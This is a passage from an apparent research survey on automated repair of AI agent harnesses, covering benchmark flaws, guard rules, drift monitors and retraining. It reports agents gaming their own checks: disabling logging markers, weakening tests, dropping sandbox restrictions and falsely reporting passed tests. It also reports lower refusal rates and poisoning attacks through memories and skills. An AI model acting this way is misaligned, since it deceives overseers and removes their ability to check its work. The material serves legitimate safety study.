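| Qwen3-235B | 20.7 | 19.3 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2 | 15.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the two models in the middle gained far more than the rest. Lin and colleagues describe this as a general pattern, but results on the other benchmarks support it less. Qwen3-235B had the second-largest gain on MCP-Atlas and the smallest on SkillsBench. Each figure is the largest of three gains, one for each model that wrote revisions, and picking the largest makes all the figures somewhat too high.

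The strongest models had less room to improve on SWE-bench, but Qwen3-32B gained little despite starting at only 3.6 per cent. On SkillsBench, it loaded a skill in only 25 per cent of its runs, compared with 96 per cent for Opus 4.6. In one run, it chose the right skill but put the request to load it inside a longer command, which the harness didn't recognise. When it loaded a skill, it followed the instructions 14 per cent of the time, according to a judging model, compared with 76 per cent for Opus 4.6. Its compliance score also fell during a run, from 0.52 just after loading to 0.13 at the end.

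These problems mainly affect repairs that the model has to read and follow. Shah and Kathrotia therefore recommend using code rather than adding rules when a small model loses track of its work.

Which model wrote the revisions mattered much less. The average gains from the best and worst writers differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark, and the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, did better than Opus 4.6 on SkillsBench. In one case, both wrote essentially the same procedure, including a step that the agent had missed. This evidence is mostly about written skills. In Xu's experiment, where each model rewrote the code of its own harness, the weaker model of each family gained less or did worse than before. Because each model used its own edits, the experiment can't distinguish poor edits from poor use of them.

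### When the evaluator rejects correct work

All these comparisons depend on tests that correctly separate success from failure. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, which many of these studies use, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems. Epoch AI (2026) later rated the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*.

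That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. An agent that solved every task correctly but failed all 82 would score 83.6 per cent. Xia and colleagues' revised harness scored 83.8. An agent can score higher than 83.6 by passing faulty tests, either because it happens to write the solution a test expects or because it memorized it in training. But near this level, further gains may have little to do with better engineering.

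If an agent fails a faulty test both before and after a repair, both scores drop equally and the difference between them is still informative. The greater risk, as on Toolathlon, is that a repair system learns from the failure. For example, a test may expect a function name that the task description never mentions, so an agent that fixes the bug under a different name fails. The system may then add a rule about naming functions to a harness that already worked. If that rule happens to produce the expected name on several tasks, the validation gate will accept it, and it may also raise scores on held-out tasks from the same benchmark.

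As with the Toolathlon audit, the rate among frequently failed tasks doesn't apply to the rest of the benchmark. An audit of failures is also likely to miss tests that accept wrong answers, because a wrong answer then counts as a pass.

### Harnesses that people maintain

Human developers also make changes that don't help. Ben Sghaier (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, kept the base model fixed and ran 35 successive releases of coding-agent harnesses. Later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls without a matching gain in quality. Users often blame the model when an agent gets worse after an update, although the harness may have changed instead.

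The growth in cost resembles that in Xia and colleagues' unrestricted search, which more than doubled token use with almost no gain on other benchmarks. Harness features, like the rules in instruction files, are easier to add than to remove. An automated system can rerun a fixed set of tasks after every edit and record the cost, but teams that edit their harnesses by hand could do the same before each release.

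## Can the same methods correct unsafe conduct as well as failed tasks?

Task repair starts when an evaluator reports a failure, but agents that act unsafely often still pass. Suppose a customer asks the shop's agent for a refund. The agent searches other customers' accounts until it finds the order, falsely claims that a manager has approved the refund, and pays the right amount. An evaluator that checks only the payment counts this run as a success, so a system that repairs only failed runs never examines it.

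The same thing happens on benchmarks. Shah and Kathrotia describe coding agents that search a project's version history for the human developer's fix and submit it. Other agents read leaked solutions even when the prompt forbids it.

Someone therefore has to define what counts as a violation and build a detector for it before any repair can start. The tests also have to cover legitimate actions the agent must still be able to take, because otherwise a guard that blocks everything would pass.

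### From a violation to a blocked call

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced a small language for writing guards. Each rule has three parts:

- The trigger is the event that activates the rule, such as a proposed action, a change in the environment or the end of a task.
- The check is a set of conditions, all of which must be true for the rule to apply.
- The enforcement is what happens next. The guard can stop the agent, ask a person, carry out a set action such as slowing a car, or tell the model to reconsider. The last option again depends on the model's judgement, so it isn't a firm block.

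One of their tests uses a simulated household robot. An instruction tells it to fill a mug with water and pour it onto a laptop, and the agent plans five steps: find the mug, fill it, pick it up, find the laptop and pour. If it carries them all out, it has completed the task and ruined the laptop. This rule prevents that:

```
rule @stop_pouring_damage
trigger pour
check !is_into_wettable_object
enforce stop
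end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", and `is_into_wettable_object` is a function that checks whether the target is on a list of things that are allowed to get wet, such as houseplants. On the next run, the agent can still take the first four steps. When it proposes to pour, the function doesn't find the laptop on the list, and the guard ends the run before the agent pours the water.

The rule can still be wrong in both directions. The last two rows below are hypothetical cases that follow from how it works:

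| Proposed action | Harmful? | What the guard does |
|---|---|---|
| Pour water onto the laptop | Yes | Stops it |
| Pour water onto a houseplant | No | Allows it |
| Empty the mug over the laptop with the separate `emptyLiquid` command | Yes | Allows it, because only `pour` triggers the rule |
| Pour water into a saucepan that isn't on the list | No | Stops it |

A synthesizer could use each mistake as a counterexample to write a better rule. But someone has to find the mistake first, because a kitchen simulator, unlike AutoHarness's game engines, can carry out a forbidden action without reporting an error.

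Wang and colleagues wrote this rule by hand, and it prevents 96 of the 250 dangerous household tasks in their dataset. With the full set of 12 rules, the robot completed none of the dangerous tasks, while its success rate on safe ones fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent.

OpenAI's o1 model then wrote the rules and the code for their checks, but people had already decided what was dangerous. For the household robot, the model received a description of the agent and its tools, three finished rules, 25 of the dangerous tasks as examples, and ten safety guidelines in plain language.

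The paper reports a precision of 95.56 per cent and a recall of 70.96 per cent for these rules. If these terms have their usual meanings, about 4 per cent of the guard's stops were unjustified, and it missed about 29 per cent of the dangerous cases.

However, the paper also describes 95.56 per cent as the share of dangerous cases stopped, which would make it the recall. The arithmetic fits this better, because the test set contained 225 dangerous tasks and 215 out of 225 is 95.56 per cent. If the rules also stopped 88 safe tasks, 215 of their 303 stops were justified, which is 70.96 per cent. The paper may therefore have swapped the two labels. If so, the rules miss only about 4 per cent of dangerous tasks, but 29 per cent of their stops are mistakes. This is a reconstruction from the percentages, but it matters for repair because it would mean the rules should be loosened rather than tightened.

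The published examples include a generated rule that missed an unsafe action and one that blocked a safe action. The first didn't flag heating a kettle full of wine as unsafe. The second, based on a vague guideline about pouring liquids, banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant.

For a coding agent, the rules o1 wrote stopped 87.26 per cent of the risky cases. Some cases got through because the rules overfitted, protecting the configuration files named in the examples but not similar ones. For self-driving cars, the rules prevented five of eight traffic violations. One rule stopped the car abruptly whenever an obstacle came within five metres, whereas the researchers' own rule adjusted the car's following and stopping distances.

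An AgentSpec rule is a lasting repair because it stays in the harness and applies to every later run. Checking the rule conditions took about 1 to 3 milliseconds in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds.

### Which written rules can the harness enforce?

Many projects already list forbidden actions in their instruction files. In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) studied 481 public CLAUDE.md files to see how many of their security rules Claude Code could enforce with built-in controls, such as permission rules that block a command or sandbox settings that limit access to files or networks. A language model classified 4,661 candidate sentences, and two security practitioners independently checked a sample of 180.

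If a control had to cover the whole rule, only 4.4 per cent of the security rules had one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.6 to 6.7. Looser standards gave 14 to 17 per cent. These examples show the difference:

| Written rule | Built-in control? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Don't run `rails credentials` | Yes | A permission rule can block that command |
| Commit and push only when asked | Yes | The harness can ask the user before running the command |
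| Publish a package only for a release | No | A permission rule can recognise the command but not the occasion |
| Never commit secrets | No | Permission rules match commands and file paths, not what a file contains |

The wording of a rule didn't reliably show whether a control existed, so a developer can write "never" in the file without knowing whether anything will enforce the rule.

Projects may still enforce some of the other 95.6 per cent of rules with hooks or a program that scans for passwords, because Yan counted only controls that need no extra code. The study also didn't check whether projects had switched on the controls that do exist. Most of the sampled projects were recent and little known, and the search for words such as "never" and "must" found only about two thirds of the security rules in the files that a practitioner read in full.

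The results suggest that automated repair could use generated code to enforce rules when the code has access to the information they depend on. A hook can search a commit for text that looks like a password, but it can't tell whether a release is under way unless the harness provides that information. A repair may therefore have to supply it before the hook can enforce a rule about releases.

A team can build working controls into a shared harness, which makes them lasting and enforced, like a permission rule. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) describes SHarD, a harness that developers install with a single command. It includes a sandbox, tool restrictions and a skill scanner. In 23 security tests, these controls were as effective as the same controls installed directly on commercial agents.

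### Correcting an agent during a run

Some misconduct is visible only over several steps. For example, an agent fixing a small bug may drift into reorganising files that nobody asked it to touch, even though a permission rule would allow each edit.

*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that monitors coding agents for such drift. At fixed intervals, a second model checks the trace so far for departures from the user's instructions, repetitive loops and repeated tool errors. If it finds one, the harness adds a corrective message to the agent's conversation. Similar classifiers had found at least one of these problems in 29 per cent of about 42,900 earlier runs, including unrequested changes in 7 per cent.

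A judging model classified the agent as recovered if the problem didn't recur in the next 15 steps and the agent made clear progress. Agents recovered in 90.93 per cent of runs with one intervention and 79.07 per cent of runs with several. The first figure is inflated because a run is less likely to need a second intervention if the first one works. The combined rate was 85 per cent, which includes some agents that would have recovered without help.

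A separate comparison shows the effect more clearly. The system found a problem in 18.6 per cent of its checks when it only detected problems, and in 15.1 per cent when it also sent corrections, a reduction of about a fifth. In a 15-day trial with half of the users, engineers had to step in 4.2 per cent less often per session.

Wink's observer stays in the harness, but each corrective message it sends affects only the current conversation, and the next run starts with the same prompt, tools and permissions. The agent can also ignore the message, as it did in 37 per cent of the unsuccessful cases that Nanda and colleagues examined by hand. The observer runs in parallel to avoid slowing the agent down, so its advice may come too late. This is a bigger problem when an agent spends a shop's money, which the shop may not get back, than when it makes a file edit that a developer can reverse.

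### Training the model instead

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study that used a similar search to change models rather than harnesses. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the task of reducing ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. The last column shows how much of the gap to a perfect score the winning method closed on the benchmarks used in the search:

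| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Abandons the truth to agree with the user | 26 |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39 |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40 |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41 |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57 |
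| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group influence what it writes | 60 |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67 |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data it processes | 79 |
| Deception | Says under pressure what it knows to be false | 82 |
| Reward hacking | Exploits the measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96 |

Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours and could choose the training method and the data. Each attempt trained the target model for about 30 minutes and returned new weights. The agents couldn't use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model, and a monitoring model read their code before each attempt. Earlier in the year, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, had also used an automated agent to reduce safety failures through further training.

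For each benchmark, the share of the gap closed is:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap. The overall result is the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, which penalises uneven progress. If a method closes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 0.57 but the geometric mean is 0.4.

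Each failure also had a held-out benchmark that the agents never saw, which had to test the same mechanism with new material. For deception, both the search and the held-out benchmark used cases in which a model lies under pressure. Lying because someone instructs it to would be a different mechanism. The leading method beat the untrained model on all ten held-out benchmarks, so the improvements weren't limited to the original questions, but this doesn't show that they extend to every form of deception.

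Chen and colleagues also ran audits in which another model invented scenarios and questioned the target over several turns. The retrained models behaved better in almost all of these audits. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

As a side effect, the training lowered scores on an instruction-following test for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These methods still passed the validation gate because, with only 200 test questions, it could reliably detect only drops of about 11 to 13 points or more. A safer model may therefore have become somewhat worse at ordinary requests.

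The study also compared the agents with 28 human safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On deception, the best method from each of several agent runs closed 85 per cent of the gap on average, while the human proposals averaged 20 per cent. This comparison favours the agents because it includes only their best methods but every human proposal. The agents' best method scored only about a fifth higher than the best human proposal.

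Anthropic doesn't consider this a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which makes it somewhat too high. Anthropic thinks the result supports having agents find promising methods and people refine them.

The agents sometimes broke the rules, and their scores didn't reveal it. A model that read the traces afterwards found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a higher score by chance. Some agents built training data that imitated a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan.

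The repair loop therefore also works when the patch is a new set of weights. Nobody can review a change to billions of weights line by line, as they can review a harness patch, and undoing it means restoring the whole earlier model. But new weights can improve behaviour that no one has written a rule for, and the change stays with the model in any harness.

### Does a block only hide the problem?

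A guard doesn't change the model's tendency to act unsafely when it can. In AgentSpec's tests, the coding agent still wrote risky programs and tried to run them. The objection to such repairs is that they block the unsafe action but leave its cause in place. If the payment code blocks a refund of 150, the shop's agent might give the customer 150 in store credit instead.

Retraining doesn't fully answer the objection, because researchers still judge the result by observed behaviour. A model might learn to behave well only in situations that resemble a test. In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the model more likely to recognise a test. They acknowledge that their evaluations are only proxies for behaviour in real use and that they didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

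But an enforced block can prevent an unsafe act without changing the agent's disposition. A limit in the payment code applies whatever the agent tends to do, which may be enough for a shop that mainly wants to avoid overpaying.

The reply is convincing only if the guard covers every route to the harmful act and has access to the facts it needs. Refunds meet these conditions fairly well once the guard also covers store credit. Deception mostly doesn't meet them. A program could check that an approval exists before the agent mentions one to a customer, but it can't check whether a message is misleading in some other way.

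When a guard is imperfect, the disposition matters again, because the number of harmful acts depends on how often the agent attempts them:

harmful acts = opportunities × attempt rate × miss rate

Suppose the shop's agent handles 20,000 refunds and attempts a forbidden payment in 5 per cent of them, and the guard misses 4 per cent of those attempts. About 40 forbidden payments will get through. If training reduces the attempt rate to 1 per cent, the number falls to 8. More could get through if the agent responds to each refusal by trying another route, since it would then be more likely to find a gap in the guard. A harness should therefore record blocked attempts and hand the case to a person when they recur. Without that record, a model whose forbidden payments are all blocked looks the same as one that never attempts any.

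## What unsafe behaviour can an automated revision introduce?

A repair can make an agent less safe than it was before, even if nobody attacks the system and the agent now completes more tasks. In experiments, one revised agent removed the evidence of its own false claims, some new versions dropped a restriction on running code, and others refused far fewer harmful requests. There are four main causes, which often combine:

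- The score leaves out something that matters, such as whether the agent still refuses harmful requests.
- The revision can alter its own evaluator or permissions.
- Lessons from past runs carry unsafe habits into later ones.
- The tasks that drive the revision contain something harmful.

### A perfect score for removing the evidence

When its conversation history grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as ordinary text, without calling the tool. In one log it reported that six tests had passed, although it hadn't run any. Zhang and colleagues tried to fix this with the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a coding agent edits its own code.

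To detect the false claims, the agent's harness wrote special markers into the log whenever the agent used a tool. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call. Each new version of the agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it could earn one point for not imitating any tool calls and, only if it earned that point, a second for using real tools throughout.

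The run lasted 150 rounds. Its two best versions reached their scores in very different ways:

| Version | Average score (out of 2) | What the edits did |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 1.67 | Improved the logging of tool calls, then tried remedies such as deleting imitated calls from the model's text |
| 114 | 2.00 | Stopped the harness from writing the markers |

Version 114 needed only two edits and left the problem unsolved. It also broke an explicit instruction not to change the markers. A system that kept only the highest-scoring version would have chosen it over version 96, which had made real progress.

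The score counted markers as a stand-in for the false claims the researchers cared about, and the agent could edit the code that wrote those markers. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions from the agent because this kind of cheating was more frequent when it could see them, but that didn't protect the markers. A shop would have the same problem if it counted double refunds from a log that its agent writes. If a patch stopped the logging, the count would fall to zero whether or not the double refunds had stopped.

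A scoring program can also contain an ordinary bug that a search then exploits. In an early version of the string puzzle used to test STOP, the system whose improver rewrites itself, some solutions returned their predictions in an array of the wrong shape. Zelikman and colleagues hadn't foreseen this, and their scoring code reported an accuracy of over 1,000 per cent instead of stopping with an error. This can happen when numerical software compares every prediction with every label. With 30 of each, it makes 900 comparisons, and if half match, dividing 450 matches by 30 gives 1,500 per cent. Anyone would notice that figure, but a bug that raised the reported accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent could easily pass for an improvement.

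### Restrictions that disappear during editing

Zelikman and colleagues also measured how often a model drops a safety restriction while improving a program. Their starting improver ran candidate solutions in a sandbox, which limits what the code can do. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each wrote 10,000 new versions of that improver. Using a simple text search, they found that 0.42 per cent of GPT-4's versions and 0.12 per cent of GPT-3.5's would run code without the sandbox.

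Adding a warning to the program didn't help. The rates rose slightly, to 0.46 and 0.17 per cent, but chance could explain the rises. In their comments, the models gave efficiency or something similar as the reason for the change, and none mentioned a harmful purpose. Zelikman and colleagues caution that a model's "intent" is poorly defined. The model may have removed something that looked like overhead.

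These figures count versions the models wrote, whether or not STOP would have adopted them. Even a low rate matters in a long search. If GPT-4's rate applied independently to each of 80 candidates, there would be a 29 per cent chance that at least one had dropped the restriction.

Selection can then favour such a candidate. When the researchers didn't strictly enforce their limits on calls to the model and the scoring function, most of the first programs still obeyed them. But the improver picked the programs that ignored the limits, because they performed better. Limits written into the improver also tended to disappear in later versions, supposedly to simplify the code. According to Shah and Kathrotia, later audits found that self-improving agents frequently weakened tests they had permission to edit.

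### Better at the work, less likely to refuse

An agent can also become less safe without changing its tests or permissions. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents that had learned from ordinary work, such as fixing software. They examined changes to the agents' model weights, memory, tools and workflows.

| Route | How the agent changed | Safety test | Result |
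|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Trained itself on tasks it had generated or selected | Harmful requests and risky computer tasks | Safety fell in all the models tested |
| Memory | Collected strategies from SWE-bench Verified tasks | Requests for harmful code | Refusals fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent |
| Tools | Wrote a tool for one task and reused it in another | 25 pairs of tasks, the second of which involved a security risk | Unsafe in 65.5 per cent of cases on average |
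| Workflow | Searched for a better way to solve short Python problems | Requests for harmful code | Refusals fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent |

The memory result is the most surprising, because the base model stayed the same and the strategies came from routine software fixes. After three rounds of collecting these strategies, the agent produced the harmful code in 20.6 per cent of cases, up from 0.6 per cent. In another quarter of cases, it neither refused nor succeeded. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely on past experience without checking whether it suits the new request. Telling the model to treat its memories only as references raised refusals to 66.9 per cent, still far below the original rate.

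In another experiment, the lessons themselves were harmful. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and the feedback they had received. Seven leading models then handled a new request with that record in their prompt. In 71.8 per cent of cases on average, they chose an action that had earned good feedback but harmed the user or the business. None of them did so without the record. In one medical case, the agent told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths, because reassurance had worked well before.

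A simulated customer-service agent similarly learned, during 100 rounds of conversation, to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. Between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Its answers to ten test questions had stayed about equally safe until round 60, when they suddenly became much less safe. This was a single simulated history, so it can't show how often such a change would happen. But a repair system that learned from customer ratings could easily adopt the same rule, which would raise its ratings while losing the shop money.

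In the workflow experiment, the search optimised only for the number of Python problems solved. The original agent wrote one answer, while the revised one wrote three and used another model call to choose among them. This selection step favoured detailed answers. In one case it chose code that would really communicate with an attacker's server over code that only printed a simulation of doing so. Developers and self-editing agents often add this kind of selection among several answers, and nothing about it looks unsafe.

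Extra attempts alone could explain most of the fall in refusals. If each attempt had an independent 36.3 per cent chance of being a refusal, all three would be refusals only 4.8 per cent of the time. A selector that always preferred an answer to a refusal would therefore bring the refusal rate close to the measured 5.6 per cent. Attempts at the same request aren't independent, so this is only a rough explanation. Telling the selector to consider safety raised refusals to 13.1 per cent.

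The tool experiment tested whether an agent would keep a flawed tool and use it where the flaw mattered. For example, the agent might write a tool to unpack an archive, then use it on an archive built to overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. The eight models acted unsafely in 56 to 76 per cent of cases. In about half of the unsafe cases the tool itself was vulnerable, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool to remove names, telephone numbers and other listed details from customer data. It later used the tool on medical records but left in ages and postcodes, which could identify patients.

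Shao and colleagues didn't compare these agents with agents that wrote new code for every task, so the 65.5 per cent figure combines any harm from reusing tools with the models' general tendency to write insecure code.

In a further test, of tools from outside, the researchers inserted malicious code into copies of eight popular software projects to make 371 samples, then asked models to turn each one into a tool. The most cautious model refused 7.3 per cent of the samples. When instructed to assess each project's safety first, it refused 69.0 per cent, so nearly a third still got through.

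The model route falls outside harness repair but is a useful comparison. Shao and colleagues measured one self-training method every ten steps and found that safety declined gradually over 200 steps. A computer-use agent that had refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites stopped doing both after training. For one model, extra safety training raised the share of safe responses from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its level before self-training.

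### When an attacker plants the lesson

In all but the malicious-code test, the agents went wrong without an attacker. But an attacker can also plant instructions in the places where a repair system stores its lessons, such as memories and skills. Suppose a tool returns text with a hidden instruction, and the harness saves that text in a project file. Days later, a user makes a harmless request that shows no sign of the attack, and the agent reads the file and follows the instruction.

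*HarnessSafe* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 328 tests of this kind, covering memories, skills, tools, handoffs to other agents, conversation summaries and shared files. In 36 of them, the planted content first enters the agent's memory, and the agent then uses that memory to write or update a skill. These 36 tests are the closest to automated repair, because a system that turns old traces into permanent rules can copy the planted content into those rules.

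The researchers ran the tests on seven widely used harnesses. With each harness's main model, attacks succeeded in between 1.3 and 13.4 per cent of cases. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate and Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.5 Flash the highest. The result depended heavily on the combination of model and harness:

| Harness | Model | Successful attacks (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.0 |
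| Claude Code | GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.9 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.3 |
| Claude Code | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.7 |
| Claude Code | MiniMax M2.5 | 54.3 |

The fourfold difference for GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that changing the harness can greatly affect safety, even when the model stays the same. It also means that a safety result for one combination of model and harness doesn't carry over to another, such as when a team moves a repaired harness to a different model.

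A low attack success rate can also hide near misses. Attacks succeeded at similar rates against OpenCode (10.1 per cent) and Hermes Agent (10.8 per cent), but failed attacks on OpenCode more often stopped after the agent had seen the planted content. In Hermes Agent, the content more often influenced the agent's work or led it to attempt an unsafe action that failed. A small revision that removed the last barrier would probably do more damage in Hermes Agent.

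To check that the stored content caused the violations, the researchers removed one part of the attack at a time. They used Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 and the 279 tests that they could run under every condition:

| Condition | Successful attacks (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Complete attack | 25.8 |
| Harmless content in place of the planted content | 0.4 |
| No storage between the two tasks | 2.5 |
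| No later task to trigger the attack | 0.0 |
| Stored content deleted before the later task | 1.8 |

Each test ran once, with the most permissive settings the harness allowed without a person present. An agent that has to ask before acting might do better. The 328 tests also came from 79 basic designs, so they overlap more than 328 separately designed tests would.

Harmful content can also enter through the tasks a system practises on. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, found that contaminated training tasks can leave insecure rules in self-modifying coding agents, and that these rules often persist after further revision on clean tasks. A faulty task can have a similar effect without an attacker, as when agents on AppWorld learned to satisfy a validator that didn't exist.

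### What arose by itself and what researchers staged

It would be misleading to add these findings together as evidence of how dangerous automated repair is, because some happened during ordinary runs and others required a deliberate attack. In every experiment, the researchers arranged part of the situation and left the rest to the agent:

| Finding | What the researchers arranged | What they left to the agent |
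|---|---|---|
| Removal of the markers | The goal and the score | The edit that removed them |
| Loss of the sandbox | A restriction in code that the model could edit | Whether new versions kept it |
| Fewer refusals after memory or workflow changes | Harmful requests after the revisions | The revisions themselves |
| Harmful choices based on past feedback | Written records or simulated customers | How it used the feedback |
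| Unsafe reuse of tools | Pairs of tasks built around known weaknesses | The tool's code and later use |
| Malicious code in outside tools | The malicious code | Whether it accepted the tool |
| Planted content in stored files | The content and the later task | Whether the content survived and took effect |
| Contaminated training tasks | The contamination | Whether it produced lasting rules |

The marker incident and the loss of the sandbox are the clearest examples of a revision that went wrong without an attacker. The fall in refusals also came from ordinary revisions, but it appeared only when someone sent harmful requests, which an agent that only fixes its owner's software might never receive. The contamination attacks didn't always work, and the researchers had to change one of the systems before an attack on it succeeded.

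None of these studies measured harm in a deployed system. *HarnessSafe* comes closest because it tested harnesses that people use every day, but the attacks took place in isolation, and its scores don't show how common such attacks are in practice. Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine in a sandbox and never deployed the agents it produced. They found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in their main coding experiments. Meta's monitoring data came from agents in daily use but didn't record whether an automated revision had caused the misconduct.

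### Can people catch these changes by reading them?

Defenders of harness repair can reply that its mistakes are easier to find and undo than those of retraining, because people can review a patch line by line but not a change to billions of weights. Zelikman and colleagues cite a version of this argument to defend their own research, and note that the simple ways GPT-4 dropped the sandbox were easy to detect.

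The argument holds for some edits. The edit that removed the markers changed fewer than 30 lines, and a reviewer who knew that the check depended on them would have rejected it. But its comments described a switch to a "structured format", so a reviewer without that knowledge could have mistaken it for tidying.

Real revisions are often much larger. In Xu's experiment, the harness that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote grew from 49 lines to 430 in five rounds and to 524 after two more. The two GLM models added 498 and 496 lines in their first round, just under the limit of 500. One person could still read a program of that size from start to finish, but the system adopted each version that passed its engineering checks without requiring anyone to read it first. A search that produces 80 or 150 versions creates far more to read, and a flaw in an early version can pass to all the versions derived from it.

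Commercial harnesses are even larger, at tens of thousands of lines according to Shah and Kathrotia. They also cite an audit of open-source agent projects in which automated tests covered fewer than half the lines of code that deal with the model. A reviewer may understand a 20-line patch and still not know which distant part of such a program relies on the lines it removes. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-editing could make their own system's code too complex for people to understand.

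Reading a revision also fails to reveal harm that depends on how the model responds. The revised workflow with three attempts and a selector was short, and Shao and colleagues say it looked innocuous. It contains no instruction to accept harmful requests. The same is probably true of many software strategies in an agent's memory. Only a test with harmful requests revealed the lower refusal rate, and retrained weights would need such a test too.

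The stronger part of the argument is that a team can often remove one bad rule or tool and keep the rest. In the *HarnessSafe* experiment, deleting the stored content before the later task prevented nearly all the attacks. A team that has kept the old weights can also undo a round of training, but it can't remove one bad lesson and keep the rest of the training.

To undo an unsafe revision, the team has to find every copy of it. An instruction copied from a memory into a skill, and then into a shared file, will survive if someone deletes only the memory. Restoring an old version can also bring back old faults, for example if it was scored before the team tightened its permission rules. If a shop's agent has spent a week giving refunds in exchange for good ratings, removing the rule that led it to do so will stop further refunds but won't recover the money already paid.

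## How can a revision be checked before it runs, and what should run if it fails?

Removing an unsafe revision doesn't undo what the agent did while using it, so it is better to catch the problem before the revision runs. Checks range from making sure the code runs to proving that a change is an improvement. Most systems rely on tests, but test results can become outdated when the agent's environment changes. A system that rejects a revision also needs something to run instead, and in some experiments the system kept running a program that had just failed its tests.

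### What each check establishes

The checks below are in order of strength. The last column gives a fault that the shop's refund agent could still have after passing.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax and a trial run | The new code starts and finishes a run | It pays refunds above the limit |
| Tests | The agent behaves correctly in the cases the tests cover | It fails in a case nobody thought of |
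| Regression comparison | The agent still solves the listed tasks that the old version solved | It breaks a task that isn't on the list |
| Statistical bound | The failure rate on similar tasks is probably below a certain level | It fails rarely, or on a new kind of task |
| Proof | A property holds in every case, if the assumptions are true | The property or an assumption is wrong |

Xu used only the weakest kind of check, and one of the four models ended up with a harness that scored below the original. Shah and Kathrotia also require the changed code to run during validation. Otherwise an edit can pass because no test reached it. For example, new code for handling a declined payment needs a test in which a payment is declined.

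### How much of an agent's code do the tests reach?

Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, measured test coverage in ten popular open-source agents. They focused on code that depends on the model's output, such as the code that reads a proposed tool call and decides whether to run it. On average, the projects' own tests ran 44 per cent of the lines in this code and 41 per cent of its branches (the alternative paths at each decision).

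Tests can also run a faulty line and still pass, as they did when the refund guard's limit was 120 instead of 100. Xiong and colleagues therefore used mutation testing, in which they planted small faults in the code and counted how many made at least one test fail. The tests caught 34 per cent of the faults on average, from 4 per cent for RD-Agent to 71 per cent for Kimi Code.

Coverage also depended on what the code did. In a sample of 700 decision points, the tests covered every outcome for half of the policy guards, but for only 18 per cent of the decisions about error recovery and 14 per cent of those about orchestration, which coordinates the agent's steps. Repair systems often edit the last two kinds of code, for example when they add a loop breaker or a way to recover from an empty turn. A revision can therefore pass all of a project's tests because few of them cover the part it changed.

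Kimi Code did better partly because its developers had built reusable stand-ins for the model and its tools, which return realistic replies and can reproduce a whole exchange. Xiong and colleagues used the same idea in HarnessTester, which has a language model write tests and supplies the setup code they need. Its tests missed most of the 250 past bugs, but they detected 43, compared with two for the best general-purpose test generator. In current versions of the agents, it found 122 bugs, 69 of which developers had confirmed when the paper was submitted.

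### Treating a revision as a software release

A better average score can hide new failures. If a revision fixes 42 tasks and breaks 28, the number of passing tasks rises by 14, but users who relied on the 28 broken tasks now have a problem. *AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) therefore treats each revision as a software release and looks at how every task changes.

In each round, AgentDevel runs the current agent on a set of development tasks. A separate model describes what went wrong in the failed runs without seeing the agent's prompts or code. AgentDevel then writes and runs a script that finds the most common symptoms, and proposes exactly one new version, the release candidate, with a statement of which symptoms it should fix. It runs the candidate on the same tasks and counts two kinds of change:

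- fail-to-pass flips, which are fixes;
- pass-to-fail flips, which are regressions.

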